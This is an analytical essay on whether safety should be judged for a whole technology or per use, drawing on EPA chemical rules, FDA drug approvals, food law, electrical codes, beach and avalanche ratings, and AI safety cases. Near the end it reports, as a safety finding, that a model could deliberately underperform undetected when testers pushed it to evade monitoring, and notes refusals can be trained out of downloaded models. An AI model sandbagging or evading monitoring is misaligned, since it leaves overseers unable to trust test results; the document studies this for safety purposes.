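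The decision also binds only courts within the Fifth Circuit. A challenge to EPA's rule on another solvent, perchloroethylene, is pending there. A case about a third solvent, trichloroethylene, is before the Third Circuit. The California Attorney General (2026) and other states filed a brief in that case in August 2026, defending a rule aimed at the risk from that chemical "as a whole". The losing parties in *East Fork* had until 14 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

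EPA is also moving its procedures toward the court's position. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reports that the final rule, which would bring back a separate verdict for each use, was still under White House review on 23 November. Until EPA issues it, the 2024 procedures remain the official rule, though they conflict with the Fifth Circuit's reading of the Act.

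### What a single verdict can catch

EPA's best argument for judging a substance as a whole was that some people are exposed to it in several places. Suppose a man works in a plant that cleans metal parts with a solvent, lives next to the plant, and uses a glue at home that contains the same solvent. If each source gives him 40% of the dose that EPA considers tolerable, each is tolerable by itself, but together they give him 120%. EPA argued in 2024 for including even minor uses because low exposures that look harmless individually may together pose an unreasonable risk.

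However, this argument did not decide the methylene chloride case. In 2022, EPA cited the substantial number of uses that exceeded its benchmarks and the irreversibility of the worst effects. Those are reasons for concern about many uses, but they do not show that any use was acceptable alone and unacceptable in combination. The best reason for judging the whole therefore remained largely untested for the chemical that brought the question to court.

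Combined exposure may not require a combined verdict. An official judging the glue could start from the dose people already receive at work and from the air, and ask whether the glue takes them over the limit. But the verdicts would then depend on each other. If the plant installs better ventilation, the glue may become acceptable, and if the plant and the glue cannot both continue unchanged, someone has to choose which to restrict. With a single verdict on the substance, EPA can acknowledge the problem first and make that choice when it writes the restrictions.

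EPA also worried about gaps in its assessments. Before 2016 it had assessed few existing chemicals, and mostly for particular uses such as paint removal. Nobody knew whether the unexamined uses were acceptable, and EPA argued that this uncertainty eroded public confidence and encouraged states to write their own rules. The 2020 evaluation of methylene chloride shows that the worry was reasonable. EPA formally cleared six uses even though it had left out surface water, drinking water and outdoor air because other laws covered them or could cover them.

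That argument supports examining every use, but an agency can do that and still give 53 separate verdicts. The 2024 procedures required EPA both to examine every use and to reach one verdict. The 2025 proposal would loosen both requirements. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), it would let EPA leave out uses and exposures that it considers unlikely to result in unreasonable risk. If the final rule keeps this provision, people could be exposed through several minor uses that EPA never examined, which is a more serious problem than separate verdicts on uses it did examine.

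### What separate verdicts can spare

The chemical 1,3-butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, is a better test of whether use-level judgements protect harmless uses than methylene chloride, for which EPA found few harmless uses. Mondaq's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation For 1,3-Butadiene* reports that EPA examined 30 uses and found that 11 contributed significantly to an unreasonable risk, all through the air that workers breathe. EPA found no unreasonable risk to consumers, to people living near the factories or to the environment. The statement "Butadiene presents an unreasonable risk" is true on these findings, but a parent who reads it could easily worry about products at home when the unreasonable risk is to workers.

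The single verdict is so uninformative because one bad use is enough to produce it. EPA said in 2024 that a substance necessarily presents an unreasonable risk if one or more of its uses do. In the weaker of its two senses, "AI is unsafe" likewise means that at least one use is unsafe, which becomes more likely to be true as the list of uses grows. If each of 53 uses had an independent 5% chance of failing, the substance would fail about 93% of the time.

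People who commented on the 2024 procedures predicted that every chemical would fail. According to the commentary in the National Law Review, EPA has since found an unreasonable risk in every chemical it has reviewed under the policy. This counts less against the policy than it seems to, because EPA concentrates on high-priority chemicals, and a chemical with one bad use would have received at least one bad verdict under either approach. But if every chemical fails, a regulator or a buyer can't use the verdict to tell a chemical with one bad use from one with fifty.

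EPA accepted part of this criticism but still insisted on a single verdict for each chemical. In 2024 it stopped using the phrase "whole chemical", because people might take it to mean that all or most uses were dangerous. It also committed to naming the uses that contributed significantly to each bad verdict and to avoiding unqualified statements about a substance's risk.

A second objection is that a bad verdict on the whole leads to restrictions on harmless uses. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief East Fork Enterprises Inc. v. EPA*, business groups made the related complaint that the approach overstated risk. EPA replied that the Act allows it to regulate only as far as necessary, so if a few uses cause the risk, it will restrict only those. The methylene chloride rule gives the critics slight support. By the law firm's count, it banned 40 uses and set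 conditions on the other 13, although EPA had named only 52 of the 53 as drivers of the risk. The bans on the other uses may also have been too broad, but for reasons unrelated to whether EPA judged the chemical as a whole or use by use.

### When a federal clearance blocks state rules

The choice of unit also affects who may regulate. If EPA formally finds that a use of a chemical presents no unreasonable risk, states generally lose the power to restrict that use. This limit on state power can matter more than the finding itself to a manufacturer that sells across the country, and it gives states that want stricter protection a reason to fear findings based on incomplete evidence.

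If EPA judges each use separately, it can clear some uses as soon as it finishes the evaluation, and the block on state rules takes effect for those uses while EPA is still deciding what to do about the others. If it judges the chemical as a whole and finds an unreasonable risk, it clears no uses at that point. States that couldn't make new rules during the evaluation may then do so until EPA finishes its restrictions, which can take years.

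EPA maintained in 2024 that only the timing differs. In its view, once it issues restrictions, they permanently block state rules for every use it evaluated, including uses it left unrestricted. EPA could therefore find that a substance presents an unreasonable risk and restrict only a few uses, and states could then be unable to regulate the others, even though nobody had declared them safe. Under this reading, a claim about the whole substance ends up blocking state rules for the same uses as a list of clearances would, though it may sound more cautious.

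### Medicines: approval for an indication

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States for particular uses, and does not have to decide whether a molecule is safe in general. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer must show that a new drug is "safe for use under the conditions prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in its proposed labelling. The label states the indication (the disease and patients the drug is for), the dose, and who should not take it. To add another indication, the company needs evidence for that one too.

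Thalidomide shows why it matters what a drug is prescribed for. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness around 1960, and thousands of children were born with severe malformations. In 1998 FDA approved the same drug for a painful complication of leprosy. Doctors and pharmacists had to register before they could supply it, and women who might become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. The drug was as hazardous as before, but the leprosy patients had much more to gain from it, and FDA had a way to keep it from pregnant women.

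Medicines also differ from chemicals in how their regulators treat benefits. FDA weighs a drug's harm against its expected benefit, which depends on the disease. A side effect that a cancer patient would accept could be intolerable in a treatment for headaches. EPA must ignore costs and other factors unrelated to risk when it decides whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. EPA can therefore at least attempt one verdict for all of a chemical's uses, whereas a single verdict on a drug would have to average the benefits to people with quite different illnesses.

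Once the FDA has approved a medicine for one use, doctors may generally prescribe it "off-label", for a use the FDA has not approved, if they judge it right for the patient. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that about a fifth of the use of common medicines in American doctors' offices was off-label, and that most of this use had little or no scientific support. The law restricts how companies promote off-label uses but largely leaves the prescribing decision to the doctor.

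*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and found more adverse events when patients took a drug off-label. The excess came from uses that lacked strong evidence, while well-supported off-label uses had about the same rate as approved ones. The study was observational, and patients who receive untested treatments may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that safety depends on whether someone has studied the use, and that official approval is only a rough guide to this.

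Off-label prescribing is a useful but limited comparison for someone buying an AI system. A vendor may have good evidence for one purpose, and a customer may sensibly adopt the system for another. But a doctor who prescribes off-label has medical training, knows the patient and can be sued. An employee who starts asking a letter-writing assistant about medicines may have none of these reasons to be careful.

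### Foods: intended conditions and case-by-case review

American food law lets a company add an ingredient to food without the approval that other additives need if the ingredient is "generally recognized as safe". The statute requires that qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe "under the conditions of its intended use". FDA's position is that the status belongs to the use and not to the substance, although the name suggests otherwise.

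FDA regulations list caffeine as generally recognised as safe in cola-type drinks, at concentrations of up to 0.02%. In 2010 the agency warned four companies that caffeine was an unsafe additive in their alcoholic drinks, partly because it can hide some of the signs of drunkenness from drinkers. The two decisions were consistent because the recognition of caffeine as safe in cola did not extend to alcoholic drinks.

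Food law also addresses EPA's concern about people who are exposed to a substance from several sources. FDA approves particular uses of a food additive, but it must consider how much of the additive people are likely to consume and its cumulative effect in the diet together with related substances. This approach depends on reasonable data about what people eat, but it is an alternative that EPA left out of its argument for a single verdict.

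A system that judges each use separately can still reach the same conclusion about all of them. In 2015 FDA determined that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of industrial trans fat, were no longer generally recognised as safe for any use in human food. The oils were in products such as baked goods, frying fats and margarine, and they harmed the heart in the same way whichever product they came from. FDA could therefore keep its usual test, since applying it to each use would give the same result.

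The World Health Organization (WHO) says in its public answers on genetically modified foods that it is not possible to make general statements about the safety of all of them. Different organisms contain different genes, inserted in different ways, so WHO recommends assessing each food individually. It adds that the genetically modified foods on the international market have passed safety assessments and are not likely to present risks to human health.

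In its first statement, WHO declines to judge genetically modified foods as a whole, as either safe or dangerous. The second statement doesn't contradict the first because it covers only a fixed set of products that have already been examined, and not a crop that a laboratory produces next year. A similar statement about AI systems would have to name the systems and the assessments they had passed.

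WHO judges each food individually, which is narrower than judging the whole technology but wider than judging each use. That is reasonable if people will eat a crop in much the same way wherever they buy it. It works less well if a crop is acceptable for only one purpose, as American regulators found with a maize called StarLink. In 1998 the EPA, which regulates crops that make their own insecticide, allowed StarLink for animal feed but not for human food, because it could not rule out that the insecticidal protein would cause allergies. Farmers and grain merchants did not keep StarLink separate from maize meant for people. In 2000 it was found in taco shells, and a large recall followed.

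Investigators never confirmed that StarLink corn had caused an allergic reaction, but EPA decided to stop approving such crops for feed alone. It did so because a judgment about one use was of little value if nobody could keep the product within that use, not because it had concluded that feed and food carried the same risk.

### Electricity: wires, appliances and supply

Electricity is the closest precedent for a general-purpose technology, and its early critics wanted something like a single judgment of the whole technology. In 1889 several people died in New York after touching overhead cables. Thomas Edison, whose companies sold direct current, wrote that year that he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely. It ran along the streets at high voltage, and he argued that no insulation would make it safe.

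Edison had a commercial interest in opposing alternating current, but the danger was real. His opponents pointed out that a transformer lowers the voltage before the current enters a house. High-voltage street lines and low-voltage household wiring needed different precautions, and a ban on the whole system would have ignored that difference. Cities put cables underground, engineers improved insulation, and alternating current became the normal form of supply.

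The electrical rules that lasted covered parts of the system. In 1882 a society of electrical engineers in London published rules to prevent fires from electric lighting, which grew into the wiring regulations that British electricians still follow. In the same year Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act, which allowed the Board of Trade, a government department, to license suppliers and impose conditions to protect the public from injury and fire. In the United States, fire insurers had a financial reason to care about bad wiring, and with their support the organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical materials in Chicago in 1894. The first National Electrical Code, a set of rules for installing wires and equipment, followed in 1897.

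An inspector could approve the wiring in a building, a laboratory could approve a switch, and a government department could license a supply company, but none of them certified electricity itself. Together these checks protected householders, but a householder could still die by taking an electric heater into the bath. Later codes added special rules for bathrooms and other wet places because ordinary precautions were not enough there.

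But regulators also took precautions with the electricity supply before they knew every use. A fuse cuts off a dangerous current whether it comes from a faulty lamp or a faulty iron, and limits on the supply voltage protect people who plug in machines invented after engineers set the limits. Because all uses share the supply, precautions there carry over to new ones. They let the designer of each appliance rely on some properties of the current, but they do not make every appliance safe.

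An AI model is somewhat like the electricity supply, since the letter-writer, the patient and the IT department may all depend on the same one. This is a reason to do some safety work on the model itself, whoever uses it. The comparison doesn't extend to the fuse, though. Electricity injures people in a few well-understood ways, mainly shock, burns and fire, and an engineer can measure the current that causes them. Nobody has an equivalent measurement that separates a harmful answer to a patient from a helpful one.

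### Which features favour which unit

Shared exposure favours judging the whole, or at least counting all the uses together, especially when the same people encounter the thing in several uses and the harm builds up, as it may with a solvent or trans fat. If the harm is also much the same in every use, a single verdict loses little information. When different people face different harms, as factory workers and consumers do with butadiene, a single verdict mostly hides the differences. An AI model's mistakes could be shared across uses, as when a hidden flaw affects all three jobs, or confined to one, as when an employee fails to check a letter.

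It makes more sense to judge uses separately when an evaluator can list them, gather evidence on each and restrict one without disturbing the others. Medicines come close to meeting these conditions because each indication has its own patients, trials and benefits. The uses of a chemical are often separable in principle, but if a regulator bans a solvent in every product, there is little reason to keep permitting its manufacture. An AI model that anyone can instruct in plain English is harder to divide by use because the user can switch from one use to another mid-conversation.

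Judging each use separately also depends on controlling diversion, the movement of a product from an approved use to an unapproved one. FDA could approve thalidomide for leprosy because registered doctors and pharmacists could keep the drug from pregnant women. EPA could not rely on anyone to keep StarLink corn out of taco shells, so it stopped giving approvals that assumed such control. A hospital that runs a chatbot on its own computers can restrict it to appointment reminders and check the logs. The developer of a model that anyone can download has no such control, so the developer's evidence would have to cover other likely uses too.

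## Using beaches, seas and mountains as a comparison

People die at beaches and in mountains every year, and millions still go. Lifeguards and forecasters have learned to give useful warnings without calling the sea or the mountains safe. Those who write about the internet and AI often cite this experience, usually to argue that people can live with a technology that is not safe as a whole.

### How lifeguards and forecasters rate danger

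Australia has more than 10,000 beaches, and most have no patrol, according to the broadcaster SBS. The coastal scientist Andrew Short surveyed the beaches with Surf Life Saving Australia, the country's main lifesaving organisation, and gave each one a hazard rating from 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 is least hazardous and 9 or 10 is extremely hazardous. The rating depends mostly on the physical type of the beach, since the shape of the sand, the tides and the usual waves largely determine how strong the currents are. Rocks, reefs and river mouths can raise the rating.

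This general rating is for swimmers in the beach's usual conditions. A storm can make a gentle beach dangerous for an afternoon, so Surf Life Saving Australia also publishes a daily rating that accounts for current weather and waves. Both ratings measure hazard in ISO/IEC's sense. To judge the risk, a parent also has to consider who is going into the water. A toddler can drown at a beach rated 1, while an experienced surfer may seek out the waves that give another beach a rating of 7.

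On patrolled beaches, lifesavers also mark a swimming area with red and yellow flags. They place it away from rip currents, which are narrow, fast flows of water that run out to sea. They move the flags when conditions change, and they put up a red flag to close the beach when the surf is too dangerous. Surfers have to stay outside the swimming area. The lifesavers are making a use-level claim, because their assurance covers only swimmers in that area while the patrol is on duty.

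Forecasters in the United States and Canada share a similar system for snow, a danger scale with five levels.

| Level | Avalanches that start naturally | Avalanches that people trigger | Advice to travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low | Unlikely | Unlikely | Watch for unstable snow in isolated places |
| 2. Moderate | Unlikely | Possible | Assess the snow and the terrain carefully |
| 3. Considerable | Possible | Likely | Choose routes cautiously and make conservative decisions |
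| 4. High | Likely | Very likely | Travel in avalanche terrain is not recommended |
| 5. Extreme | Certain | Certain | Avoid all avalanche terrain |

An avalanche forecaster gives a danger level to one region for one day, often with different levels for the high slopes and the forest below. The level reflects how likely avalanches are, how large they could be and how widely they could occur. Even level 1 means only that avalanche conditions are "generally safe", and a skier can still fall, freeze or get lost.

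The avalanche danger level also isn't enough to judge whether a particular trip is wise. A walker in a flat valley, well away from any slope, may be in less danger at level 4 than a skier on a steep face at level 2. Canadian skiers therefore also have a scale that grades routes by how much they expose people to avalanches, and a planning chart that combines the route's grade with the day's danger level.

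### What the drowning figures measure

In 2024/25, 154 people drowned on the Australian coast, according to Surf Life Saving Australia's *National Coastal Safety Report 2025* (2025). Of these, 82 drowned at beaches, all at unpatrolled beaches or outside patrol hours.

The toll was similar a year later. Royal Life Saving Australia's *National Drowning Report 2026* (2026) records 151 coastal drowning deaths for 2025/26, including 66 at beaches. Men's Fitness' *Of the 151 people who drowned last year on the Australian coast* (2026) adds that 134 were men, and two-thirds of these men drowned more than a kilometre from a lifesaving service.

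Adam Weir, the chief executive of Surf Life Saving Australia, said that the absence of deaths at patrolled locations in 2024/25 reinforced the case for choosing a patrolled beach (Royal Life Saving Australia, 2025). That is sensible advice, but comparing zero deaths with 154 doesn't show how much good the patrols do, because many of the 154 people would not have been between the flags in any case. Only 50 of them had been swimming or wading, and 72 died somewhere other than a beach, such as on rocks or out at sea.

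The comparison also needs a denominator. Surf Life Saving Australia distinguishes the number of deaths from the rate per 100,000 residents, but prefers exposure-based rates for estimating risk. These count only people who go to the coast and can allow for how often and how long they go. The choice of measure can change whether a year looks like the worst on record. The 154 deaths were the most since records began in 2004/05, but the rate of 0.56 per 100,000 residents was slightly lower than the 0.58 of 2015/16.

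To compare patrolled with unpatrolled swimming, we would want deaths per million hours in the water for each. The organisation's survey is a rougher guide because it counts visits rather than hours in the water. Residents of New South Wales made half of their last ten coastal visits to patrolled beaches, and Queenslanders made 46%. So a shortage of visitors to patrolled beaches can't explain why nobody drowned between the flags. But some of those visitors may stay on the sand all day or swim 200 metres from the flags.

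In the survey, better swimmers were more likely to choose unpatrolled beaches, while weaker swimmers favoured patrolled ones. This probably makes unpatrolled water look less deadly than it would be for an average swimmer, so the raw figures may understate the benefit of patrols. However, lifesavers also put the flags in calmer water and close the beach in the worst surf, so some of that benefit comes from where and when people swim and would remain even if nobody watched them.

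A year without deaths can also be partly luck. If an average of three people a year drowned between the flags, about 5% of years would have no deaths by chance alone. Kikar HaShabbat's *עונת הרחצה הסתיימה והנתונים המזעזים נחשפים* (2026) reports that five of the 35 people who drowned in Israel in the 2026 bathing season were at approved beaches with lifeguards on duty. Another 20 were at beaches where bathing is prohibited, six were at beaches with no official status, and four were at approved beaches outside lifeguard hours.

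Surf Life Saving Australia estimates that at least 1,500 more people would have drowned in 2024/25 without its lifesavers and lifeguards, who carried out 8,207 rescues. If rescues saved all 1,500, nearly one in five of the people rescued would otherwise have died, which is hard to verify. But even a tenth of the estimate would be 150 lives, about as many as were lost on the whole coast that year.

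The same data can produce a figure for the coast as a whole. Australian adults made more than 630 million visits to it in 2024/25, and there was about one drowning for every four million visits. This rate is rough, because the deaths can include children and foreign tourists, whose visits the survey did not count. The average is of little use to a family deciding where to swim, because it combines a patrolled beach at noon with a remote one at dusk. People seem to understand the difference, since only 14% of the adults surveyed considered the beach very hazardous, but 57% said this of unpatrolled beaches.

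### The same image for different policies

The best-known use of the beach as a model for technology policy is *Swimming between the digital flags*, a 2025 speech to the National Press Club by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant. She described children splashing in the waves while lifeguards and parents kept watch. The parents are confident, she said, "not because the ocean is safe" but because Australians have learned to live beside it.

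She used the comparison to support several measures. From 10 December 2025, a new law would require social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms that failed to do so would face penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents would face none. Schools and parents would also teach children to recognise deepfakes and manipulation, which she called the closest thing to online swimming lessons.

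The beach comparison supports the lessons but not the minimum age, because Australians let small children into the sea under supervision. Inman Grant answered that the law is a delay, not a ban, and gives children time to learn to swim. Beginners learn in a shallow pool, so the comparison could fit if children had somewhere gentler to practise in the meantime. It doesn't fit the duties on platforms, because no company runs the ocean. For these duties, Inman Grant instead likened the big technology companies to an extractive industry and asked them to provide the lifejackets and guardrails expected of other consumer businesses.

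She had used the same image before with a different emphasis. eSafety's *Helping Aussie kids swim between the flags online* reports her earlier statement to a parliamentary committee that Australians "do not fence the ocean" or keep children entirely out of the water. She also warned then that age bans for social media would be hard to measure and enforce until good age-checking systems were in place. By the time of the Press Club speech, Parliament had passed the law and she believed the technology was ready. She therefore supported the minimum age because of these two changes, not because of the beach comparison.

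An American committee had already compared the internet to a swimming pool. In 2002 the National Research Council, which advises the United States government, published a report on protecting children from online pornography. CBS News quoted the report as saying that locks, fences and pool alarms all help, but that "by far the most important thing" is to teach children to swim. But the National Academies' *No Single Solution for Protecting Kids From Internet Pornography* (2002) said that no single approach, whether technical, legal, economic or educational, would be sufficient. *Youth, Pornography, and the Internet*, an article on the report in Issues in Science and Technology, called the pool analogy "apt, if imperfect".

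The two comparisons lead to nearly the opposite of what one might expect. The committee put education first even though a pool has an owner who can build a fence, while Inman Grant used the ocean, which nobody can fence, to support an age limit.

The evidence on drowning doesn't support relying on one measure for everyone either. Royal Life Saving Australia reports that 11 children under five drowned in 2025/26, 39% below the ten-year average, and credits pool fencing, legislation and public education. A fence probably matters more than lessons for a two-year-old, who can't be relied on to swim to the side. Older children have more to gain from learning to swim, partly because they will visit unfenced places.

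Lessons can also leave people more confident than they should be. Surf Life Saving Australia found that 46% of adults were confident they could spot a rip current, but fewer than half of them could do so when tested with marked pictures. When the organisation gave another group two unmarked pictures and asked them to highlight the current, only 6% found it in both. A teenager who has had a lesson on deepfakes may be similarly overconfident about spotting them.

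People who know the beach well still disagree about how to manage it. In *The tide isn't turning*, Andre Slade (2025) looked at the same 154 deaths as Weir and reached a different conclusion. Slade, who owns an ocean-swimming website, argues that nobody can patrol beaches around the clock, so lifesavers should put less effort into control and more into education, skills and flexible patrols. Anyone who wants to manage AI "the way we manage beaches" therefore has to say which approach they mean.

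### Laws of the sea and models from ecology

A 2023 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, suggests that the history of ocean governance is a better guide to governing AI than the more common comparison with nuclear weapons. Its main model is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which, together with related agreements, covers shipping, pollution and seabed mining, among other things.

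The convention divides the sea into zones and gives states different rights and duties in each, rather than declaring the sea safe or dangerous. A coastal state has wide powers near its shore, for example, while a ship on the high seas is mainly the responsibility of the state where its owner registered it. These rules assign responsibility for activities that cross borders, as AI services do. But shipowners can register their ships in countries with lax rules, and an AI company might base itself in such a country for the same reason.

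The blog post draws another warning from the slave trade. Britain banned the trade in 1807 and sent ships to stop it, but even the Royal Navy could not police the whole South Atlantic, and the trade continued for decades. The case shows that a ban can fail for lack of enforcement, although this is also true on land.

One reader of the post objected that humans never made the ocean, and that we should simply regulate what we build. This is a good objection to treating AI as a force of nature, but it does not undermine the argument about borders. A more relevant difference is that companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are on some country's territory. A government can inspect a data centre more easily than a ship in mid-ocean, so it may be able to do a lot before other countries agree.

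*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical models from ecology rather than an image of nature. It derives three indicators of risk from theoretical ecology's models of populations and ecosystems, and discusses the limitations of the analysis.

A simple equation from ecology, which is not necessarily one of theirs, shows what this kind of borrowing involves:

> dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

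Here N is the number of animals, r is their growth rate when food is plentiful, and K is the number the available food can support. The population grows quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches K. Suppose a researcher applied this equation to AI agents that could copy themselves. N would be the number of running copies, and K might depend on the computing power they could obtain. The researcher would have to explain how to measure both, and the equation could then be used to predict a curve.

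If the agents did not follow the curve, the researcher could change the model or give it up. It is much harder to say what observation would show that AI is not like an ocean. But a mathematical model can also be a bad match. An AI company that runs short of computers can buy more, whereas rabbits cannot add to their supply of grass, so the carrying capacity, K, may not stay fixed long enough for the equation to be useful.

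### A test for comparisons

Before relying on a comparison of this kind, a reader can put it through four steps:

1. Name the feature that the two things share.
2. Check that this feature causes the conclusion in the familiar case.
3. List the differences, and ask whether any of them would weaken or reverse the conclusion.
4. See whether the opposite policy follows equally well.

People use the ocean to support at least two conclusions about technology, and some hold up better than others under this test. One is that the public can use something that is not safe as a whole. The ocean and technology are alike in that the danger varies greatly with the place, the time and the activity. At the beach, this variation explains why people can swim with tolerable risk, because lifesavers can find the gentler water and keep swimmers in it.

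AI also carries very different risks in different uses, as the examples of the letter, the medicines and the unread commands showed. But flags work only because swimmers can see them, and nothing marks when a chatbot user moves from one use to another. The conclusion therefore holds only where someone can provide an equivalent of the flags that users will notice.

The other conclusion, that AI's dangers are a fact of life and so users must learn to cope with them, is much weaker because AI differs from the sea in several ways.

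Nobody made the sea, so responsibility for safety at a beach falls on the people around it, such as councils, lifesavers and swimmers. An AI model has a developer, who chose how to train it and when to release it. Dividing responsibility for AI the same way would leave out the developer, who has the most control over the hazard.

Companies can also change their products more fundamentally than engineers can change the sea. A developer can retrain a model, and a social media company can switch off endless scrolling. Engineers can build a breakwater, and ski resorts set off small avalanches with explosives before opening their slopes, but no one can remove rip currents from the ocean. Companies' changes can make their products less safe, too. Inman Grant mentioned a press report that YouTube had loosened its moderation, and said such changes make it difficult to judge a platform's safety at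 a single point in time.

A rip current does not change in response to safety flags, but a scammer will reword a message that a filter catches. Inman Grant expects teenagers to try to get round the age limit, for example with software that hides their location. A good safety record is therefore weaker evidence online than at the beach, because a safeguard that has worked so far may fail once people have studied it.

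Finally, unlike the sea, AI spreads through sales. Hotels sell seaside holidays, but they don't bring the sea to new places. AI companies earn money by putting their products into more places, such as hospitals and offices, so people's exposure to AI depends partly on commercial decisions. A government can influence those decisions, for example by restricting how companies sell a product to children.

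The final step is to check whether the comparison also supports the opposite policy. We teach children to swim, which suggests education, but we also fence pools, which suggests restricting access. Lifesavers sometimes close a beach, which someone could cite to argue for suspending an AI service. An opponent of all these measures could reply that adults may swim at almost any unpatrolled beach. Because the comparison can support all of these policies, it gives us no reason to choose between them.

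### Whether the danger is a given

In *Beyond Safety*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Rony Yuria (2025) argues that in much of the debate about children online, people accept a dangerous environment as it is by asking how to keep children safe in it. Yuria says we should ask instead why the environment is dangerous and how to redesign it.

Yuria's own comparison is with a crime-ridden neighbourhood. People who think only of safety would give the children alarms, adult escorts and advice on when to go out, or keep them away altogether. Yuria would rather redesign the neighbourhood. Yuria adds that adults also fall for manipulation and conspiracy theories online, so it is a mistake to assume that only children are vulnerable. If that is right, a minimum age would leave much of the problem unsolved.

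The neighbourhood is a better comparison for the internet than the ocean is, because people built both and can rebuild them. But the essay is less clear about who would do the rebuilding and who would pay for it. Yuria says the approach would not require giving up freedom of speech or movement, which may be too optimistic. To show people less hateful or false material, someone would have to decide what counts as hateful or false, and Yuria finds a similar difficulty in laws against "harmful" content.

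Whether a danger can be changed depends a lot on who has to deal with it, and when. A mother whose son is using a chatbot tonight cannot retrain the model. For her it is much like the sea, and her best options may be to teach him, watch him or keep him away from it. The company that runs the chatbot could change it next week, so it can't claim that the danger is out of its control. A model that anyone can download falls in between. Its developer can choose what to release but can't recall every copy afterwards, so a regulator who steps in after the release may have to manage the danger as lifesavers manage the surf.

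### What an analogy can establish

The beach is one of many analogies for AI. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas reviews 55 others, including a brain, an alien, a tool, a weapon, a pollutant and the new electricity. He does not try to choose the best one. In his view, an analogy cannot really be "wrong", only more or less tenuous and more or less suitable for a given purpose.

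Maas takes analogies seriously because they can affect policy. Calling AI a product, for example, suggests that ordinary product-safety law is enough. In copyright cases against the makers of image generators, the plaintiffs called the generators sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Critics of that description preferred to compare them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would suggest that training a model does not infringe copyright. To choose between these analogies, a judge would have to find out what the models store.

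The effect of a metaphor on people's opinions can be modest. Maas cites a 2011 study in which some participants read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The "virus" group put more emphasis on public-health measures, but most people in both groups still favoured law and order.

A harsher view is that we should give up most analogies about AI risk, because people mistake them for evidence. One popular analogy compares AI to a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when small but may attack its owner when it grows up. Comparing AI to a golden retriever would give the opposite impression, and neither comparison shows which animal is the better match. The chimpanzee shows that a creature can be friendly when young and dangerous later, but to show that this is likely to happen with AI, we need an argument about how developers train AI systems and how those systems behave.

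This criticism is largely right about systems that already exist, because we can test them. It is harder to apply to future systems, since nobody has a detailed and well-tested model of those. A forecaster who says that current trends will continue is also judging which past cases resemble the future. But she can at least say which trend she means and what would prove her wrong, as the ecologists can with their equations.

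Analogies work best against sweeping general claims, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Beaches are a good counterexample to the claim that the public should never have access to anything that nobody can certify as safe. Australians swim in an ocean that no one has certified, and almost all of them return safely. Beaches also show that a dangerous domain can contain a tolerably safe use.

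A company that claims its chatbot is like the water between the flags needs evidence about the chatbot. It would have to show which uses fall between the flags, how often people come to harm there, and how many users go outside them without noticing.

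## Testing a claim meant to hold in every use

Nobody can test a general-purpose model in every use, because nobody can list all the uses. A developer who claims that a model is safe no matter who uses it therefore needs indirect evidence, and developers offer two kinds. One is an inability argument, in which they show that the model lacks an ability that some serious harm requires. The other is the model's good behaviour in a large and varied set of tests, from which they infer that it will behave well elsewhere.

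A model's lack of an ability prevents only the harm that depends on that ability, so a model that can't help hackers may still give a patient bad advice about medicines. A broad set of tests can cover both bad advice and reckless commands, but it may miss rare failures.

### Showing that an ability is missing

*Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI, sets a high bar for an inability argument. The system must be too weak to cause the harm even if its developer let anyone download it and removed every restriction. To show this, the developer has to:

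1. Name the harm, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity.
2. Ask a red team to list the strategies by which users, or the system itself, could cause it.
3. Design "proxy tasks", which the system would have to manage if it could carry out those strategies.
4. Train the system to do the tasks, for example with recordings of people doing them, and show that it still fails.
5. Show that it will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.

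Suppose there are two routes to the blackout. An attacker could find a flaw in the power company's software and write a program to exploit it, or he could trick an employee out of a password and then operate the controls. A model that cannot find software flaws is no help with the first route, but it may write an excellent message to the employee. The developer therefore has to find a gap in each route:

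> A model cannot cause a harm if every route to the harm requires at least one ability that the model lacks.

If the red team overlooks a route to harm, good results on the other routes prove little. *Safety Cases* therefore asks developers to show that their red team is about as good as the users at thinking of strategies. That standard is hard for a few dozen testers to meet when a model has hundreds of millions of users.

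For an inability argument to hold, the user must also be unable to supply the missing ability. A model that lacks knowledge of electrical controls could still be dangerous if its user is a power engineer who knows them well and only needs help with the software. Inability arguments are therefore most convincing when the missing ability is rare and hard to buy.

Training the system on the proxy tasks matters because a model may fail a test even if it has the ability, because it misunderstood the question or refused to answer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* puts two different claims under one type of argument. The first is that a system cannot cause serious harm however people modify or use it, and the second is that its training makes it refuse forbidden requests. Only the first is an inability claim. Someone who downloads a model can try to train the refusals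 out of it, so a tester has to do the same before concluding that the model lacks the ability. A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that developers were relying primarily on their systems' lack of dangerous abilities to argue that the systems could not cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched such an argument for a widely available system. The sketch set "red lines" for dangerous abilities and gave evidence that the system had crossed none of them. The paper offered it as an illustration and did not claim that an argument of this form would be sound.

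A test result showing that a model cannot do something also needs to state how long it holds. A company that runs a model on its own computers can retest it after each change and withdraw it if the result changes. Once people can download the model, the result has to cover a period with no clear end, because someone may retrain the model or connect it to better tools years later.

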